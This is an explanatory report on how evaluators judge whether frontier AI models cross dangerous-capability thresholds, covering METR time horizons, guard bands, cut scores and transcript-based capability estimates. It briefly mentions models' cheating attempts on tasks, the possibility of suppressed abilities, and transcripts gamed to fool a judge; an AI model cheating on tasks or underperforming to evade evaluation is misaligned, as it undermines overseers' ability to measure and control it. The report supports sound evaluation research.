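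METR then looked for reasons why this estimate might be too low. Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating attempts as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Budgets above 5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) made little difference, and OpenAI's own agent software appeared to do worse than METR's. To check for saturation, METR combined the best agent's result on every task into one hypothetical agent, which had a horizon of about 10 hours. This overstates what any single agent could do, but it suggests that a much better model could have scored higher on the suite.

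METR then extrapolated the trend, using the pessimistic end of its estimates for both the model and the rate of growth. That gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

METR had to reason about how researchers work to connect 20 hours with a tenfold speed-up. If checking and correcting an AI's code takes a fraction r of the time it would take to write it, the speed-up can't exceed 1/r. METR thought r was above a tenth in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need nearly full automation with little checking. Models that still failed many day-long tasks seemed too unreliable for that. METR also noted that agents had generally done worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark.

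The argument is persuasive for the model METR tested, because every correction left that model far below the level of concern. It is less secure for later models. METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also assumed that the trend would hold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR later estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. This suggests that a comfortable margin can disappear quickly, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, and METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

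### Verdicts without an informative score

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, so the company could no longer point to a low score as evidence that the model was below the threshold. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company based its verdict on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not do this.

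Even if the 16 answers were independent, a unanimous "no" would still be compatible with about one in six of the company's researchers disagreeing. Asking more people would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct an error they all shared. The 16 respondents might not have had time to learn what the model could do with better tools, and they all worked for the company whose model was under review.

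The risk report that Anthropic published that month covered Opus 4.6 and drew partly on a staff survey about use of the model. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR could make these criticisms of the argument without believing that the model had reached the threshold.

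Much of Anthropic's other evidence was not public. Besides the survey, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but most readers had only Anthropic's summary.

The same difficulty was worse for Mythos Preview in April. Its gains exceeded the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was already accelerating research. Anthropic attributed them to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that the remaining evidence had limits, since performance trends are noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports are subjective and may be unreliable. It had also discovered mistakes late in its testing that could have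 made it underestimate the model.

METR also relied on indirect evidence when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model's time horizon depended so heavily on how the cheating attempts were scored. (The same choice had changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of only about 1.4.) METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

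METR's own test had added little evidence, so its conclusion rested mostly on what it expected before testing. That is reasonable for a threshold as high as full automation, but it would miss a model that broke sharply with the trend. The other scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to approve the publication. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

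### Acting before the evidence is in

A developer that cannot determine whether a model has reached a threshold can apply the safeguards for that threshold anyway. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of "High" and chose the label as a precaution.

The step to Critical took about seven months. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and on 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, starting with selected organisations. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model at Critical, its highest threshold, if the safeguards are sufficient.

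Anthropic took a similar approach to the CB-1 threshold. It thought it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed it, and applied the corresponding safeguards, including automated filters that block dangerous requests in real time.

Developers who apply a label as a precaution don't have to wait for proof that may come too late, and a false alarm mostly causes inconvenience and lost sales. But precaution also makes the labels harder to interpret. "High" can mean that OpenAI has good evidence of a capability or that it lacks good evidence against one. Someone who used the date of the first "High" model to measure progress in hacking would partly be measuring the quality of OpenAI's tests.

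### Has Anthropic's AI research threshold been passed?

In November 2026, a dispute arose over a threshold in Anthropic's policy that looks unusually numerical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes and explains the policy's two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings the gains that would take two at the baseline rate.

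For the doubling to count, Anthropic must compare the pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, since the pace of progress also depends on factors such as computing power for experiments.

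Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and an index now rises by 24 points a year, compared with 12 in a typical earlier year and 14 a year in the fastest earlier stretch (all invented figures). The pace has doubled relative to the typical year, but is only 1.7 times that of the fastest stretch.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covered models up to 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of 2. As Zinner reports, METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and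 at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement was mainly about how to interpret a result so close to the threshold.

Later estimates were no more decisive. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Because that is only a lower limit, it doesn't show whether the threshold had been crossed. On 5 November, METR published its wider study of the company, which gave an estimate of about 2 for October. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, then said that based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

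Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's report without naming Cotra. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

The company's position changed before that report appeared. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The next day, it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models"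 and its overall rate of progress.

The two documents are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. The system card covered one model, while the prospectus covered the direction of the company's research. Cotra reached the same verdict as Anthropic, but she thought the existing evidence already met the definition, whereas Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen next.

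A sensible argument for letting expectations count is that by the time a benchmark trend bends upwards, the research that caused the change is already finished. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred, and added in the 2 November version that this had happened before. If developers wait until the data show a clear doubling, their safeguards could fall a model or two behind.

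But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts during its study, but Anthropic had them removed from the published version.

When Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met, it also left open what would change, saying it was still evaluating the implications. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by this point Anthropic had planned to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and to make its models harder to steal. The company's policy also calls for systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended and for external review of its risk reports. It sets out more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

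## How likely is a wrong verdict near a threshold?

An evaluator deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold can make two mistakes. A missed crossing is a verdict of "below" on a model that is at or above the threshold, and a false alarm is a verdict of "above" on a model that is below it. Every estimate has some error, so the evaluator can't rule out both mistakes, but they can work out how likely each one is and decide which to guard against more.

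Suppose a developer has set a threshold at 160 points on a scale like the ECI, and a new model's estimated level is 158. The error follows a bell curve, and the evaluator has a flat prior, which treats all levels as equally likely before the test. The posterior distribution is then a bell curve centred on 158, and the chance that the true level is at or above the threshold T is the part of the curve beyond 160:

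P(true level ≥ T) = 1 − Φ((T − estimate)/SE)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre.

Ihle and Bynke calculated standard errors of roughly 0.75 and 4 points for scores of 50% and 95% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The larger one is typical of a nearly saturated benchmark. With a standard error of 0.75, the threshold is 2.67 standard errors above the estimate, and the probability is 0.4%. With a standard error of 4, the threshold is only half a standard error above the estimate, and the probability is 31%.

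| Estimate | Chance of being at or above 160, standard error 0.75 | Chance of being at or above 160, standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | almost 0% | 11% |
| 157 | 0.003% | 23% |
| 158 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 159 | 9% | 40% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 161 | 91% | 60% |

At 158, either evaluator could truthfully report that the best estimate is below the threshold, but only the one with the smaller standard error has come close to ruling out the capability.

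### Costs and guard bands

Whether a 31% chance is acceptable depends on what the mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is at or above the threshold, and let a missed crossing be k times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving the safeguards off then has an expected cost of k × p, and applying them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Safeguards are due when

k × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1)

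If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are warranted once the probability that a model has crossed the threshold exceeds 10%. On a bell curve, 10% of the area lies more than 1.28 standard errors above the centre, so the cut-off for safeguards is 1.28 standard errors below the threshold. For a threshold of 160, the cut-off is about 159.0 if the standard error is 0.75 and 154.9 if it is 4. A model estimated at 158 would therefore need safeguards only with the larger standard error.

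Metrologists call the gap between the threshold and the working cut-off a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces guidance from JCGM, explains how to set one when a factory or regulator checks whether a product is within its permitted limits. Without a guard band, an item whose measured value is right at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Industry often defaults to a guard band of two standard errors, which keeps the chance that any accepted item breaks the limit to at most 2.3%. In the example, this would move the cut-offs to 158.5 and 152.

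Each kind of mistake tends to fall on a different party. OIML calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For AI thresholds, the public bears most of the cost of a missed crossing, while the developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm. (Confusingly, metrologists also call a wrongly accepted item a "false positive", which in writing about dangerous capabilities would normally mean a false alarm.)

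A guard band reduces the risk of accepting a bad item but increases the risk of rejecting a good one. In one of OIML's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors a machine makes are outside the permitted range. Inspection with a narrow guard band catches nine of the 10 but also rejects seven of the 90 good ones. The manufacturer knows these proportions because it has measured a sample of resistors with a much more accurate instrument. AI evaluators have no such instrument, so they can't find out how many of their verdicts were wrong.

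A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. Police who measure speed with a 2% standard error and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h. This suits cases where the authorities must prove an offence. But a developer that waited until it was 95% sure that a model had crossed the capability threshold could wait longer if its tests were less precise. It would do nothing until the estimate reached 161.2 with the smaller standard error, or 166.6 with the larger one.

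Some rules allow a third verdict of "inconclusive", including rules in the guide to deciding whether samples comply with a limit from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry. An evaluator who wanted 90% confidence in either direction would call estimates between 159.0 and 161.0 inconclusive with the smaller standard error, and those between 154.9 and 165.1 with the larger one. The wider range is half the size of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. OpenAI gave this kind of verdict when it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The developer still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and if missing a dangerous capability is nine times as bad as applying safeguards needlessly, it should apply them.

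According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers who follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their model evaluations.

### What exam boards know about cut scores

Schools and licensing bodies have long had to turn verbal standards, such as "competent to practise", into pass marks, called cut scores. In *Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2025) teach several ways to calculate a cut score, most of which start with a panel of experts. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend 10 to 15 judges. The judges typically meet for at least two days, after other educators have described what a student at each level should be able to do.

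In the widely used Angoff method, each judge imagines a student who barely deserves to pass and estimates that student's chance of answering each question correctly. If the chances on four questions are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the judge's cut score is their sum, 2.4 out of 4. The judge is in effect estimating one point on the calibration curve, the expected score at the threshold.

Zieky and Perie stress that there is no "true" cut score for the panel to discover. The panel's figure is provisional, and policymakers may move it because scores fluctuate at random, or because they think failing a student who deserves to pass is worse than passing one who deserves to fail. Such an adjustment is a guard band, chosen by policymakers rather than by the experts who judged the questions.

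A similar panel could place an AI threshold on a capability scale, but its task would be harder. Teachers have met many borderline students, but if no model has crossed a threshold, the judges can't have seen one that only just reaches it. They would probably disagree a lot. If 13 judges placed the threshold at 160 on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the standard error of that average would be about 3 points. Combining this with the error in the model's estimate raises the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 0.4% to 26% for the more precise benchmark, and from 31% to 34% for the other. OIML treats limits as constants, which is reasonable for resistors, but for AI the location of the threshold may be more uncertain than the model's estimate.

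Exam boards also estimate how often their verdicts will be wrong. Rudner (2005) points out in *Expected Classification Accuracy* that any classification based on test scores will put some people in the wrong category. To estimate how many, an analyst calculates, for each true ability, the chance that the estimated ability falls on the wrong side of the cut score, then weights that chance by the number of test-takers with that ability. Standard errors vary along the scale, so the ones near the cut score matter most. An exam can be very precise for average students and still be poor at deciding who gets a distinction. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that AI evaluators test at the critical difficulty and within a margin of it.

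In a report on classification with item response theory (IRT), Lee (2022) distinguishes accuracy, or agreement with the true category, from consistency, or agreement between two sittings of the same test. Both can be estimated without a second sitting. Lathrop, who wrote free software for the calculation, says the inputs include the fitted item parameters and the cut score.

To see how this works for AI, suppose that models have six possible true levels, all equally common, and that the standard error is 4:

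| True level | Chance of an "above" verdict, cut-off at 160 | Chance of an "above" verdict, cut-off at 154.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 154 | 7% | 41% |
| 158 | 31% | 78% |
| 162 | 69% | 96% |
| 166 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 170 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

With the cut-off at 160, 87% of the verdicts are correct, and two tests of the same model agree 81% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 154.9 reduces accuracy to 78%, but the share of dangerous models that the evaluator misses falls from 13% to about 1%. False alarms rise from 13% of the safe models to 44%. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors falls by more than half. Accuracy is a poor way to judge a safety test because it counts both mistakes equally.

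### Where the simple rule fails

The formula works only if the estimate has no uncorrected bias. If weak elicitation had lowered the estimate by 2 points, the correct estimate would be 160 and the probability of a crossing would be 50% on either benchmark, up from 31% on the saturated one and 0.4% on the precise one. An overlooked bias therefore distorts the probability most when the evaluator is most confident that the threshold has not been crossed.

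The rule also fails when the posterior is bimodal. Suppose a score fits capability levels of 154 and 162 equally well, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.75. The mean is 158 and the overall standard deviation is 4.1, almost the same as for the saturated benchmark, so the formula gives a 31% probability that the level is above 160. The real probability is 50%, because nearly all of the upper peak is above 160. With a threshold of 163, the formula overstates the probability, giving 11% when the real figure is 5%. For a bimodal posterior, the evaluator has to add up the probability above the threshold directly.

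A perfect score may show only that a model is above some level, such as 158. The evaluator then has no central estimate from which to measure the distance to the threshold. A flat prior with no upper limit is useless here because it puts almost all of the probability on absurdly high levels. The chance that the model has reached a threshold of 160 is 50% if the evaluator's prior halves with every 2 points of capability, and 25% if it halves with every point.

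Even an ordinary estimate can depend heavily on the prior when the standard error is large. Say one evaluator expects the new model to be at 152, judging by its predecessors, and a colleague expects 160. Both priors are bell curves with a standard deviation of 4. After an estimate of 158, these are their probabilities that the model has reached the threshold:

| Prior centred on | Standard error 0.75 | Standard error 4 |
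|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 160 | 0.4% | 36% |

Both would leave the safeguards off if they used the better benchmark. With the saturated one they disagree because they have different expectations of new models, and the 10% rule can't resolve that difference.

Developers also run many tests, which increases the chance that at least one gives a wrong result. If a model is safe and ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance is lower if the tests share sources of error, as they often do. A standard remedy is to divide the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives each test a rate of 0.5% and brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive. If a model is two standard errors above the threshold on one skill, the test for that skill would miss it 36% of the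 time at the 5% rate and 72% of the time at the 0.5% rate.

The risk of missing a crossing also adds up across models. If a developer clears ten models that each have a 10% chance of being above the threshold, it should expect one of them to be above it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is above it is about 65%. Anyone who wants to limit the total risk from a year of releases would need a stricter rule for each model.

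### Can anyone put numbers on a catastrophe?

The nine-to-one ratio was invented, and critics can reasonably object that nobody knows the real one. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so there is no record for estimating how often one would follow a missed crossing or how much harm it would do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to develop. Even metrologists concede that the consequences of a wrong decision can be hard to assess in food safety or environmental protection. A cut-off as precise as 154.9 could make the guessed ratio behind it seem more reliable than it is.

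Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) supply some numbers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their success rates, attack volumes and other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, where the objection is strongest, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

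A developer who never states how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm still assumes something about that ratio when deciding whether to use safeguards. Leaving them off at an estimate of 158, with a standard error of 4 and a flat prior, makes sense only if a missed crossing is at most 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to defend for a threshold that concerns mass casualties, even if nobody can give an exact ratio. With a standard error of 0.75, the same decision is right for any ratio up to about 260.

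A rough estimate of the ratio is often good enough, because raising it from 9 to 90 lowers the cut-off by only about one standard error, which is 0.8 points on the precise benchmark and 4 on the saturated one. Disagreements about the ratio therefore move the cut-off less when the benchmark is more precise.

The reply is weaker for very small probabilities, because they depend on the far end of the bell curve, where its shape is least certain. If the evaluator had estimated the standard error of 0.75 from only five repeated measurements, the appropriate distribution would have fatter tails, and the 0.4% would become 2.8%. Leaving the safeguards off would then be right only if a missed crossing were at most 35 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 260 times. For the saturated benchmark, the same change would only raise 31% to 32%. A calculated probability of 0.1% is therefore not much reassurance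 when a missed crossing could be thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeals to the precautionary principle where the data don't allow a complete assessment of a risk. This suggests which side of the threshold the cut-off should be on, but evaluators still have to choose the cut-off. An evaluator who can't defend one ratio could publish the ratio at which the verdict would change, so that regulators and the public can judge whether they accept it.

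## What can evaluators do when the benchmark no longer separates models?

A developer whose benchmark has saturated can apply safeguards early and accept more false alarms. If it wants a more precise estimate instead, it has to write harder items, extract more information from the answers to the existing ones, or look for evidence outside the benchmark.

### Harder items and adaptive tests

Harder items move the steep part of the calibration curve up to the new models' level, but the developer has to guess what that level will be. Suppose it can run 120 items, each with a slope of 2. It could give them all a difficulty of 3, or write 40 each at difficulties 1, 3 and 5. The last column of the table shows an adaptive test, which uses about ten items to find the model's rough level and takes the other 110 from whichever difficulty suits that level best.

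| True level | Standard error, all items at difficulty 3 | Standard error, items spread out | Standard error, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The adaptive test is nearly as precise at every level as the concentrated test is at its best. The developer still has to write about 330 items to have 110 suitable ones for any model, so adaptive testing reduces the work of running the test but not of writing it. It also doesn't help above the hardest items in the bank. A model at level 7 would get nearly everything right, and the standard error would return to about 0.34.

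*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, ATLAS, built from the results of more than 3,000 models on five older benchmarks. After each answer, ATLAS updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item at random from the five most informative at that level. It stops once the standard error is small enough, but never before 30 items. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 items, ATLAS used 41 items on average. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole item bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. With 100 randomly chosen items, the average difference was 0.240. The gain was much smaller on WinoGrande, where 70 adaptive items did only slightly better than 100 random ones.

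These savings depend on knowing the items' difficulties in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tests may have no bank of calibrated items. A developer testing for a dangerous skill may also need items that cover every part of it, even if they aren't the most informative ones. Difficulties estimated from old models may not suit new ones. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error under the strictest stopping rule rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126.

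For agents, the main expense is the tasks. If two specialists each complete 50 new tasks that take 32 hours, they will work 3,200 hours, not counting failed attempts. At $150 an hour, which METR (2026) paid developers in an early trial of AI tools, their wages would be $480,000. With recruitment, failed attempts and higher rates for rarer skills, the total could easily pass a million dollars.

That money would buy only moderate precision. If the slope were as shallow as the one METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate of a model's horizon from 50 independent tasks near that horizon would have a standard error of a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Errors in the human times would add to this uncertainty. If individual times vary as much as in METR's earlier data, the average of two would be within a factor of about 2.2 of the right figure 80% of the time.

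### Making old questions harder

Answer pooling takes far less work, because it makes existing multiple-choice questions harder without any new writing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took several questions about the same passage, put all their answer options into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model can often get an ordinary question right without knowing the answer, by eliminating three implausible options, but this is harder in a pool of 20, where many of the wrong options are right answers to other questions about the passage.

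All the models did worse on pooled questions, but the best ones lost the least. On QuALITY, a reading test, the weak Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70% to 47%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%. If the curve's slope stays the same, Gemini's drop makes each question about 1.7 times as informative about it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, Gemini fell from 89.8% to 88.6%, which would make each question only about 10% more informative. Pooling therefore helps mostly with models that were relying on elimination, which are seldom the ones near a capability threshold.

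Eltahir and colleagues also report how often a model gets a whole group of questions right. For Gemini on QuALITY, this was 79% before pooling and 68% after. The 79% describes the same answers as the 95.5%, so a developer who switched from one to the other would learn nothing new about the model, even though 79% looks much less saturated.

Evaluators can also record more than whether an answer was right. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) combines right and wrong marks with the length of a model's written reasoning, and estimates ability accurately with fewer items than ordinary item response theory (IRT). The method relies on a stable relationship between reasoning length and ability, which a new training method could change.

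### What a correct answer reveals about the model that gave it

Two models can both solve a task, one directly and the other after a long series of mistakes. The difference is visible in their transcripts, which are full records of how each model worked, including its reasoning, its commands and their results. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026 by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tested whether such differences can be used to estimate capability when scores no longer separate models.

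The researchers simulated saturation with past models on benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used those from one period, seven or eight in each subject, as references for predicting the capabilities of eight models from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They fitted an IRT model to the unsaturated items and treated the resulting capability levels as the true values.

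The prediction methods had access only to transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items, with at most 100 items per subject. The baseline ignored the transcripts and gave every new model the average capability of the reference models. One method used simple text features, such as length and the number of hedging words. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's content. A third had a language model rate each transcript from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, a language model read two correct transcripts for the same item and decided which came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first.

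The judge's preferences still have to be converted into a capability level, and the researchers did this with another logistic curve:

ln(wins/losses) = k(C_new − C_reference)

The researchers estimated the sensitivity k from comparisons between reference models whose capabilities are known. If k is 2 and the judge prefers the new model's transcript to a reference model's 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1.0, and dividing by k places the new model half a unit above the reference. The researchers averaged these estimates over references and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more consistent. They left out any benchmark on which the judge's preferences did not rise with capability.

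These are the average squared errors for the 16 new models of late 2025 and early 2026:

| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Text features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

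Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold, from 1.37 to 0.26, so the typical error fell by less, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. In a test that also accounted for each method's uncertainty, pairwise judging was the only method to beat the baseline overall. Within individual subjects, it beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

The baseline was also easy to beat, since it assumed that new models would be no better than the average of the previous period. In coding, the models of early 2026 were on average about one unit above those of late 2025, which accounts for most of the baseline's error on them. A forecast that assumed continued progress would have beaten the baseline too. The researchers didn't include such a forecast, so it is hard to say how much the transcripts would improve it.

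An error of half a unit is large when comparing the eight models of early 2026, which differed by only about that much in science. Pairwise judging could confirm that they were better than their predecessors, but it would be a poor way to rank them.

#### Where the method failed

The researchers repeated the science and mathematics predictions for earlier periods, back to early 2024. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten cases: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

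The failure in early 2025, when the study's first reasoning models appeared, is the most worrying because the method missed a real jump in ability. These models were trained to work through problems at length before answering. In mathematics, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, more than the gap between the best and worst reference models. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but with so few models the improvement could have been chance.

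Checking the method on the reference models could not have revealed the problem, because none of them was a reasoning model. Text features did even worse on mathematics in that period, with an average squared error of 578. An evaluator relying on either method would have made the largest errors on the models that had improved most, and those errors would have supported a false rule-out claim.

The 5.3-fold reduction also depends on a lenient definition of saturation, which counted an item as saturated even if weaker reference models failed it. Under that definition, the squared error of pairwise judging was 19% of the baseline's. It rose to 49% when the researchers kept only items that every reference and new model had solved. On those items, the error remained low for coding, at 19% of the baseline's, but reached 118% for science, which is worse than ignoring the transcripts. Short answers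 to science questions probably give a judge less to compare than long programming transcripts do.

The method works best when the judge can read the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models usually hide. When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

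Pairwise judging costs $55 to $105 for a whole period's models, far less than 3,200 hours of specialist work. But it is unclear what the judge is responding to. In one physics example, the judge preferred the stronger model's solution for its fuller derivation and missed a mistake in it. A developer could presumably train a weak model to write impressive derivations, or a strong one to leave them out. In mathematics in early 2026, the predictions got worse as the judge read more transcripts, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random noise. For now, the method is more useful for flagging that a new model may be stronger than its score suggests than for showing that it isn't.

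### Trials, surveys and records of use

A threshold usually concerns what people could do with a model. An uplift trial measures this directly by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with people who have none. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) ran a trial with 153 novices doing laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic code. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI access did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains in intermediate progress.

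The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose the novices were split into two equal groups and 10% of those without AI completed a task. If AI doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference less than half the time. The trial also ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026.

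The same review contrasts this trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study had ten participants for its written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 for its coding tasks. One person's answers are correlated, as are results on related benchmark items, so ten people answering many questions each provide much less information about novices in general than the number of answers suggests. The two results are compatible, because a model can be very good at answering questions about laboratory work without improving anyone's manual skill.

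People can also bias a trial by refusing to take part. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

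METR considers the second result unreliable. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. For example, if a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. If the programmer holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will find a saving of 12.5%. This bias will probably grow as the tools improve, which would make the trial less reliable as its result becomes more important.

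Surveys are quicker. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research* reports median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, and adds that there are reasons to doubt gains of that size. With 349 respondents, sampling error is a minor problem compared with people misjudging what they would have achieved without AI. Anthropic's survey of 16 researchers had both problems. METR asked about value because speed can overstate the gain. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they might never have built it.

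Evaluators can study records of actual use instead of relying on people's memories. METR (2026) estimated from the January 2026 transcripts of seven of its technical staff that the coding agent Claude Code sped up the tasks it helped with by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's real gain, since doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't make a person create ten times as much value. If AI speeds up half of someone's work tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

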